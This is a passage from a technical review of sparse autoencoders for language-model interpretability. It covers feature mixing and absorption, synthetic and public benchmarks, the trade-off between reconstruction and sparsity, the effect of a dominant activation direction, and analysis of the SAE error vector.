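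If the directions are exactly A and B, the SAE reconstructs A perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it loses one of them, so the average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first direction is instead a mixture proportional to 0.6A + 0.4B, the error is 0.31 when A occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur. The average over all inputs is then 0.15, so the incorrect dictionary has a lower error than the correct one.

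An even better dictionary keeps A and replaces B with a direction halfway between A and B. The SAE uses A when A occurs alone and the halfway direction when both occur, with zero error. Both directions match patterns in the data, but no SAE feature represents B by itself.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for simplified SAEs without biases. If some inputs contain more true features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error. Tilting one of the active directions slightly towards an omitted feature lowers the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

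An experiment with five features confirmed this. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and the first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed some of the first feature into each of the other four directions, even though it started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was negative, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of the first feature. In a language model, this could put a negative component of "Harry Potter" into an SAE feature for French poetry. Uncorrelated features did not mix in these experiments, although the proof requires only that features occur together. The biases may explain the difference, because they can absorb the average contribution of a missing feature.

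A larger test used 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher comparing the two on a trade-off curve would therefore reject the correct dictionary. None of the trained SAE's directions were fully correct at an L0 of 5, whereas many were at an L0 of 18. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training did not fully repair the dictionary, but lowering it from 20 to 11 did.

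Mixing also changes what a small reconstruction error means. The correct dictionary leaves the features that exceed the budget in the error vector, but a mixed dictionary moves part of them into the reconstruction, where they are attributed to other features. An experimenter who changes one coefficient then changes several true features at once.

In real models the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign that SAE directions mix features. Directions that contain pieces of the same features should overlap more. In the 50-feature test, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of SAE directions was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few SAE features as inputs worked best near that value. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below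 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

This evidence is indirect. In one Gemma layer, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of L0, which rules out very low values but does not identify a best one. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some directions seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single correct L0 for the whole dictionary.

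### Absorption

When one feature implies another, an SAE can learn wrong features without any reconstruction error. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both facts will represent them together on that word. A correct dictionary would use two SAE features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". The SAE can instead use only one, by adding the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

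*A is for Absorption* reproduced feature absorption with four perpendicular true features of strength 1. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE feature for the first was active only when the second was absent, and the SAE direction for the second became a sum of both. The L1 penalty favors this solution. When both features are present, the correct dictionary needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, while a single direction of length 1 halfway between them needs one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activation, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem.

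The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085 is active. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a trained classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. However, feature 1085 has a coefficient about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

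To test whether the model uses the "starts with S" component of feature 1085, the researchers set the feature to zero while leaving the reconstruction error in place. The model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they set any other SAE feature to zero. The effect disappeared when they removed the component from feature 1085 and repeated the test.

An experimenter who tested only feature 6510 on this word would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the first letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, and more often in wider and sparser ones.

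### Larger tests and common benchmarks

An SAE can fail to recover the true features even when they are independent and its L0 is correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gives the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 (at a cosine similarity above 0.8), although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

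*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds correlations and hierarchies among the true features. Its standard data set has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and it recommends SAEs with only 4,096 directions, because real SAEs probably also have fewer directions than there are true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own, recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly.

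When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. Their more flexible encoder apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error. This matters to the dispute over stronger encoders because it means a stronger encoder can reduce reconstruction error without better identifying the features in the activation.

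The best SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting true features, while classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.974. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the features more accurately, but the SAEs were trained without labels. The ranking of architectures depends on the data. Matryoshka SAEs did best here but were among the three architectures that failed in *Sanity Checks*, whose data have no hierarchy.

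Synthetic data can also test the benchmarks themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and compared each SAE's scores on three common metrics with how closely its directions matched the true ones.

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few SAE features to detect a concept. Its rankings had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true quality for concepts within the SAEs' reach. With 16 features per classifier, though, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so the metric could not separate good SAEs from better ones.
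- Targeted probe perturbation removes the SAE features that matter most for one class and checks whether detectors of related classes stay intact. At its standard setting, the correlation was −0.03.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts and removes the SAE features linked to the unwanted one. At the standard setting of 10 removed features, the correlation was 0.65, but a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed features, the correlation was −0.64.

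Both metrics that failed work by removing SAE features and measuring the effect, and researchers use the same method to support causal claims. A successful removal is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

### The limits of synthetic data

In all these data sets, activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which may not be true of real activations. Some concepts in language models seem to lie on circles, for example, and a list of separate directions describes a circle badly. Even if real activations are such sums, nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how they form hierarchies, so the experimenter has to guess.

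Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a minimum test. They argue that an SAE that fails when its central assumption is true is unlikely to work on a language model, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will. The first claim depends on how realistic the data are, because synthetic data can be harder than real data. *Sanity Checks* has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so even an L0 of 200 would mean one for every twelve. The directions in *SynthSAEBench* overlap, by the paper's estimate, about as much as a billion features would in a model of that size.

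Most of these data sets also have no network that computes anything from the activations, so researchers cannot use them to test which errors would change a model's behaviour. Their error vectors contain only what the experimenter put into the data, so we can learn little from them about what the error in a real model contains.

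## Measuring the trade-off in language models

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with. They usually judge SAEs by how much reconstruction accuracy is lost as sparsity increases, and plot this trade-off as a frontier curve.

To make the curve, the experimenter fixes the language model, the layer, the dictionary size and the training data, and then trains several SAEs that differ only in λ or k. Each SAE processes text that it did not see in training, which gives one value of L0 and one measure of fidelity, such as the FVU or the loss recovered. These two numbers are the SAE's position on the plot, and the frontier is the line through the points. Delisle and Tan measured four public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which give two points on each of two curves:

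| Dictionary size | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 42 | 0.245 |
| 16,384 | 82 | 0.206 |
| 65,536 | 38 | 0.213 |
| 65,536 | 74 | 0.177 |

At an L0 of about 40, the larger dictionary has a lower error than the smaller one. With 38 active features, it is about as accurate as the smaller one is with 82.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs in this second way, by varying λ on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, so the researchers gave the L1 SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair. Some of the curves had kinks where fidelity fell as L0 rose, which the researchers attributed to difficulties in training. Small gaps between two curves may therefore come from a few bad training runs.

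A frontier curve does not show which L0 is correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that the error fell smoothly as L0 rose, with no "knee" where extra features stopped helping. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features. But the curve might be smooth even if there were one, since in the synthetic tests described earlier, the error kept falling long after L0 had passed the true number of active features.

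### From Pythia-70M to GPT-4

Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the activation at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and a perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

The error floor that Gao and colleagues found for SAEs on GPT-4 comes from a formula that they fitted to the normalised squared error. For a TopK SAE with n features, k of them active, it is:

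E(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term contains n, so the second is the floor. For k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20. It gives these errors for different dictionary sizes:

| Active features | 131,072 features | 16.8 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
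| k = 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 in the smaller dictionary lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.34. Getting the same improvement at k = 32 would require a dictionary nearly 20 times as large. Gao and colleagues were not sure at first that there should be a constant term, but it substantially improved the fit.

The last column is an extrapolation, since their largest SAE had 16 million features. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activation. The errors also depend on the language model. At k = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

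Gao and colleagues warn that comparing the reconstruction errors of dictionaries of different sizes is not entirely fair, because a larger dictionary lets more information through. Identifying one feature takes 17 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 features and 24 bits in one of 16.8 million, so two descriptions with the same L0 can differ in length.

### Why loss recovered looks high

The Pythia-70M result shows how generous the loss-recovered score is. Perplexities of 25 and 40 correspond to losses of 3.22 and 3.69. Suppose that zeroing the activation leaves the model guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.82. The loss recovered is then

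(10.82 − 3.69) / (10.82 − 3.22) = 7.13 / 7.60 = 0.94

An SAE that raises the model's perplexity by 60% scores 94%. It would still score 90% if it raised the perplexity to about 53, more than double the original.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored so high even though it raised GPT-4's loss by as much as losing 90% of the pretraining compute would. A language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. In an invented example where loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss 12% higher, say 2.24 instead of 2.00. If zeroing the activation gives a loss of 12, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 still scores 97.6% loss recovered.

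Gao and colleagues consider lost compute the more natural measure. But calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for models of the same kind, and few people outside the company that trained the model know this. The plain rise in loss can be calculated without that knowledge or a zeroed baseline, though its meaning depends on how good the model was to begin with.

Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs for GPT-2 did less damage by this measure than other designs with the same squared error and L0.

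### Whether a better frontier means better features

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They scored each SAE on eight measures, including loss recovered, feature absorption, and how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where that feature is active.

BatchTopK had the best frontier and L1 SAEs the worst with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven types, but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual L0 range, including absorption and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing SAE features can alter one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts unchanged. L1 SAEs, despite having the worst frontier, were best at detecting a concept with a single feature when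 L0 was above 200.

Increasing dictionary size involved a similar trade-off. Larger dictionaries generally improved both loss recovered and the accuracy of feature descriptions, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers suspect that large dictionaries split general features into narrow ones. No L0 was best for everything, so they recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. This is lower than the L0 of about 200 suggested by the overlap between SAE directions in the previous section.

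These findings depend on the quality of the measures. Matryoshka SAEs led on five, but two of those, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly in Chanin's synthetic tests. Chanin also ran the benchmark five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a different random seed each time. With 50 features removed, the targeted perturbation score averaged 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for one run of each to reliably tell them apart. With 500 features removed, scores on both measures fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

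The case for Matryoshka SAEs is stronger than this suggests, because RAVEL's overall score barely changed between seeds, and Chanin's audit did not cover absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also did best in *SynthSAEBench*. However, their advantage in spurious correlation removal did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because small models represent the tested concepts less clearly.

The benchmark is little help in detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that were distinguishable from random variation between runs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Reconstruction scores are therefore the most precise measures available, which may explain why researchers keep using them even though they measure the wrong thing.

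SAEs also rank differently on a test with ambiguous words than on the frontier. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and two different meanings in the other half. In a good SAE, the word's strongest feature should be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different if the meaning changes. On GPT-2 Small, ReLU SAEs had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers had developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve the frontier.

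However, this test uses only one feature per word. An SAE could represent "space" with one strong feature for the word itself and weaker ones for its meanings. It would fail the test even though its description distinguishes the meanings.

### Recent suites of SAEs

Newer public SAEs are trained for more than sparsity and reconstruction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma models (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million features. Their training adds a penalty that prevents features from being active too often and a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. For four layers of each model, the suite offers a range of dictionary sizes and L0 values, so users can choose a point on the trade-off.

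He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a suite of SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-1.7B, they trained JumpReLU SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160 at every layer. They measured the share of variance explained (one minus the FVU) and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. Doubling the target L0 hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally made the rise in loss smaller.

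The two measures also disagreed across layers. The variance explained was substantial in almost every layer, but the damage to predictions was much greater in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, and shrank again in later ones. He et al. suggest that features mix more strongly at this early stage. Alternatively, at least in the residual stream, most of the variance may lie in one direction that any SAE reconstructs well.

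### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan examined this problem in ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The massive activations that put most of the variance along one direction occur at certain tokens, often the first in a text. Early feed-forward layers produce these activations, and later attention layers place much of their attention on those tokens. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside the dominant direction content variance.

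Let w be the dominant direction's share of the total variance. The FVU is then a weighted average:

FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(content)

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the dominant direction accounted for less than 0.3% of the total squared error. The first term is therefore close to zero, which gives

FVU(content) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989, so the error in the content is about 890 times as high as the reported figure. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model on which they checked it. All the SAEs in the following table are TopK SAEs with k = 64 from the middle layer of the model, with four features per dimension:

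| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has by far the lowest ordinary FVU of the six SAEs, 180 times lower than that of the SAE for Gemma 2 9B, but it also has the highest content FVU.

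The factor 1/(1 − w) depends on the language model and the layer, not on the SAE. Two SAEs for the same layer therefore keep their order on a frontier curve, as long as both reconstruct the dominant direction well. But the curve looks much flatter than it should. In a set of GPT-2 SAEs, raising k from 32 to 128 increased the variance explained only from 99.2% to 99.5%, while the content FVU fell from 0.18 to 0.11. This could be why L0 had so little effect on the variance explained in He and colleagues' SAEs. Delisle and Tan did not test those SAEs, but in the related model Qwen3-8B-Base, the dominant direction accounted for more than 99% of the variance at two of the three layers they measured.

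Choosing between two SAEs by FVU alone can even favor the worse one if the better one reconstructs the dominant direction less accurately. Whitening, for example, rescales the activations before training to even out the variance across directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this made the total error 2.4 times as high but lowered the content error by 39%. The language model also predicted text better with these reconstructions than with those of the ordinary SAE.

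The models depend on the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations' component along it with the average value, the loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, using a separate average for each position in the text restored the original loss almost exactly, so the direction contains little information there about what the text says. An SAE can get most of its FVU score, and probably a good part of its loss-recovered score, from reconstructing this direction.

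### Why the most important features change between runs

Delisle and Tan found that the features whose removal raises a model's loss most are less likely than features overall to reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 5 to 11% of the top 50 features by effect on loss had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another run, compared with 47 to 63% of all features.

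Most of the unstable features point partly along the dominant direction. Each SAE has 38 to 106 of these features, about 1% of the dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them reappear in another run. When the features are combined, their components perpendicular to the dominant direction cancel, as in the two-feature example in the section on the L1 penalty.

The effect of removing one of two features depends on the angle between them. Suppose they lie at 80 degrees on either side of the dominant direction and together reconstruct a vector of length 1 along it. Deleting both leaves a squared error of 1, but deleting only one leaves 8.3, because the other's sideways component is no longer cancelled. A ranking based on single deletions therefore reflects this lost cancellation more than how the model uses each feature.

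Part of the instability comes from using zero as the replacement value. Delisle and Tan also replaced each active coefficient with other nonzero values that the same feature takes elsewhere. In GPT-2, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 5.5% to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B the share reached only 27.5%, so using nonzero values does not solve the problem in every model. The two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, had little instability to begin with, as 87% and 92% of their top-50 features already had a match.

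### What an L1 term changes

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs makes their top features more reproducible, to a degree that depends on the penalty's strength β. In GPT-2, the share of matched top-50 features was 15% at β = 0.03, 52% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.3. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 16% at β = 0.01 to 94% at 0.1. At β = 10, L0 fell from 64 to 8 and the content FVU more than doubled, to 0.54.

β = 0.3 worked in the first series of GPT-2 runs but left almost no features active in a second series, which had a different limit on the size of training steps. Even with the penalty, the autoencoder still uses more than one feature to describe the dominant direction. At β = 0.3 in the first series, the number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to about 1,300, but most of them now reappeared between runs.

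The type of SAE has a similar effect on how reproducible the top features are. In L1 SAEs, 95 to 100% of the top-50 features had a match in all eight models tested. In the models with a strongly dominant direction, the top-50 features of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reappeared less often than the average feature. For Gated SAEs, the share of top-50 features with a match ranged from 11% in GPT-2 to 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. The designs that improved the frontier by removing shrinkage thus tended to make the most important features less reproducible.

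### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan's own remedy, which they call bypass, leaves the sparsity objective as it is. They subtract the average activation and compute the dominant direction v from the training data. For each activation x, they then remove the component (v · x)v, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the SAE's output:

x̂ = SAE(x − (v · x)v) + (v · x)v

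The results for the same six models are as follows, with the ordinary SAE first and bypass second:

| Model | Top-50 features with a match | Content FVU | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% → 92% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% → 99.5% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 |
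| Gemma 2 2B | 87% → 93.5% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% → 94.5% | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Reconstruction probably improves because bypass frees up features. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features to describe the dominant direction. Bypass also stores one extra number per token for the removed component, but this explains only part of the gain. With k reduced to 63 to compensate, 68 to 80% of the improvement remained in three models and 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

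The 44% reduction in damage to Qwen-2.5-7B would look small on the loss-recovered scale. If zeroing the activation gave a loss of 12, the score would rise only from 98.8% to 99.3%.

For an existing SAE, researchers can instead exclude from the ranking the features that point partly along the dominant direction. This removes at most 4% of the features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 have a match in another run. The newly selected features also work better in interventions. Delisle and Tan changed up to five features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". They counted an attempt as successful only if the preference switched with coefficients from a sentence with a different subject, but not with coefficients from a sentence where only another noun had changed. On Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from zero with the original top 50 to 32% with the new selection. It rose from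 zero to only 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and stayed at about 65% in Gemma 2 2B.

Bypass has other limits. It copies the dominant component without explaining it, so the dictionary doesn't capture what the model does with that component. Outside Qwen-2.5-7B, the content error fell by less than 5%, and substantial error remained in every model. The share of all features that reappear between runs stayed between 44% and 68%. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features to detect sentiment or topic improved or worsened by no more than one percentage point on average. With bypass, written descriptions predicted the activity of the top-ranked features better in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction has only 11% of the variance, did not have the problem that bypass repairs.

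### How far this affects public SAEs

The size of the problem depends on which tokens are included. Delisle and Tan used passages of at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. Leaving out the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from about 97% to 4% or less in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For a public SAE on Pythia-160M, the content FVU was eight times the ordinary FVU with 128-token passages and one and a half times with 2,049-token passages.

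Many developers of public SAEs also exclude extreme tokens or rescale the activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it. On these rescaled activations, their content FVU is only 3% higher than their ordinary FVU, but on the original activations it is 10.9 times as high. For Qwen Scope, another suite from 2026, the typical ratio of content FVU to ordinary FVU is 99 on all tokens. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowers it to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. An SAE can therefore look accurate on the tokens its developers kept and fail on the ones they left out. At layer 7, for example, Qwen Scope's FVU on all tokens is above 1, so its reconstructions are less accurate than always guessing the average activation.

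In Gemma Scope 2, the content FVU is typically about twice the reported FVU. At layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 60 has an FVU of 0.11 and a content FVU of 0.25. With an L0 of 21, the values are 0.15 and 0.33. Across 44 public SAEs for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models, with L0 values between 20 and 127, the content FVU ranged from 0.11 to 0.44.

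## Statistical analysis of the error vector

An SAE's error is a fixed function of the activation and can be computed exactly with the SAE. Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error a far simpler function could predict by fitting linear regressions from the activation to the error. They expected the regressions to predict little if the error were close to noise. The regressions predicted the error well, and the part they failed to predict behaved differently from the predictable part as SAEs grew.

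### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested them on the rest. The dominant direction discussed in the previous section should matter little here, because Delisle and Tan found that the content FVU is typically only 2 to 5% higher than the ordinary FVU in the two suites of SAEs that Engels and colleagues used.

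The first regression predicts the squared length of the error, ‖ε(x)‖², as a · x plus a constant, where the vector a and the constant are fitted. It explained 70 to 95% of the variance in most cases, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active features or the language model's loss on the token, did much worse. The identity of the token was a better predictor than the activation only in the first few layers.

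The second regression predicts the error vector itself, using a matrix B and a constant vector c:

ε(x) ≈ Bx + c

The regression explained between 15 and 72% of the variance, with the highest values for narrow and sparse SAEs. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the score is an average over coordinates, which can differ from the predictable share of the whole error. Suppose the error has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the regression explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The average is 50%, but the regression explains only 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the total variance of 10, or 26%.

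### The linear and nonlinear parts

The second regression splits the error in two:

linear error = Bx + c

nonlinear error = ε(x) − (Bx + c)

The activation is then the sum of the reconstruction, the linear error and the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the variance in x that remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction:

FVU(nonlinear) = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + c)

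where R² is the share of variance explained.

At a fixed L0, wider SAEs had smaller errors, and the regression explained a smaller fraction of the error. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of the error therefore stayed almost constant in the middle layers, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. As an invented example, suppose a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the regression explains half of the error, which leaves a nonlinear FVU of 0.15. A wider SAE might have an FVU of 0.22 with 32% explained, which also leaves about 0.15. In four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part.

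To explain the pattern, they model an activation as a sparse sum of true features plus a dense component, meaning anything that no small set of directions can describe. An SAE with m entries learns the m most common features, with some inaccuracy. If feature i has strength wᵢ and direction yᵢ, and the SAE's versions of these are ŵᵢ and ŷᵢ, the error is

ε(x) = dense component + Σ (wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ) over learned features + Σ wᵢyᵢ over absent features

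The first sum is the error the SAE introduces in features it has learned. A wider SAE learns more features, so the second sum shrinks, while the dense component and the introduced error may stay about the same.

An absent feature produces linear error if its direction y is at right angles to everything else in the activation. The error then contains (y · x)y, which is a linear function of x. Introduced error often isn't linear. For example, if a feature in the dictionary has strength 0, 0.3 and 2 on three tokens, and the SAE drops any value below 0.5, the error along the feature's direction is 0, 0.3 and 0. No single multiple of the strength gives all three values. This would explain why widening an SAE reduces the linear error but leaves most of the nonlinear error. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain in a very wide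 SAE. The dense component could account for this remainder.

Engels and colleagues tested this interpretation on data whose composition they could control. They used an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, in place of activations and passed them through the SAE again. They hid dictionary entries to simulate absent features, added noise to the input to simulate a dense component, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

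The same test failed on sums of random directions. Even without noise, the share of variance left unexplained rose and then fell as the number of missing features increased, when it should have stayed constant. Missing features can therefore contribute to the nonlinear error, depending on how the directions are arranged. The three-part interpretation of the error assumes that true features are arranged more like SAE directions than like random ones, which nobody can check directly.

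### Larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

SAEs of different widths also make their largest errors on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60, and multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant. The result predicted the larger SAE's squared error well, though less accurately as the difference in width grew.

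Their model accounts for this too. The smallest of these SAEs already has about 16,000 features, so it has learned the most common ones. Much of its remaining error on a token consists of the dense component and the introduced error, and both remain in a larger SAE's error. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error barely changed. Adding the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the forecasts' unexplained variance by up to 5%.

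The average FVU may be a poor guide for someone studying one prompt. If an SAE badly reconstructs the tokens that matter, a wider SAE with the same L0 probably will too.

### Do the two parts differ in kind?

Any regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder, so the split alone doesn't show that the two parts differ in content. Engels and colleagues ran three tests to check whether they do.

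The first test applies the size regression to the linear and nonlinear error separately. A vector's squared length is a linear function of the vector if the vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either absent or present at a fixed strength, though this isn't true of vectors in general. For example, suppose a vector x is built from two features with unit directions v₁ and v₂ and strengths 2 and 3. Its squared length is 4 if only the first is present, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. The dot product of x with a = 2v₁ + 3v₂ gives the same values, because the first feature contributes 2 × 2 and the second 3 × 3. If strengths vary or directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate. The size of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable in this way. The size of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests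 that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features.

For the second test, they chose an SAE with 16,000 features whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to write descriptions of 1,000 features from each new SAE and to predict from the descriptions where the features were active. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear error.

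These differences are small and come from one SAE at one layer. The linear error was also hard to describe sparsely. If it consisted mainly of common, sparse features that the first SAE had no room for, the new SAE would probably have explained more than 46% of it. Very rare features could be an exception, since an SAE needs many examples of a feature to learn it.

The third test measures whether the language model uses each part of the error. The researchers replaced x with x̂ plus one part, and measured how much less damage this did than replacing x with x̂ alone. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more. The model therefore uses the nonlinear error too, even though that part is hard to describe.

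### Two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

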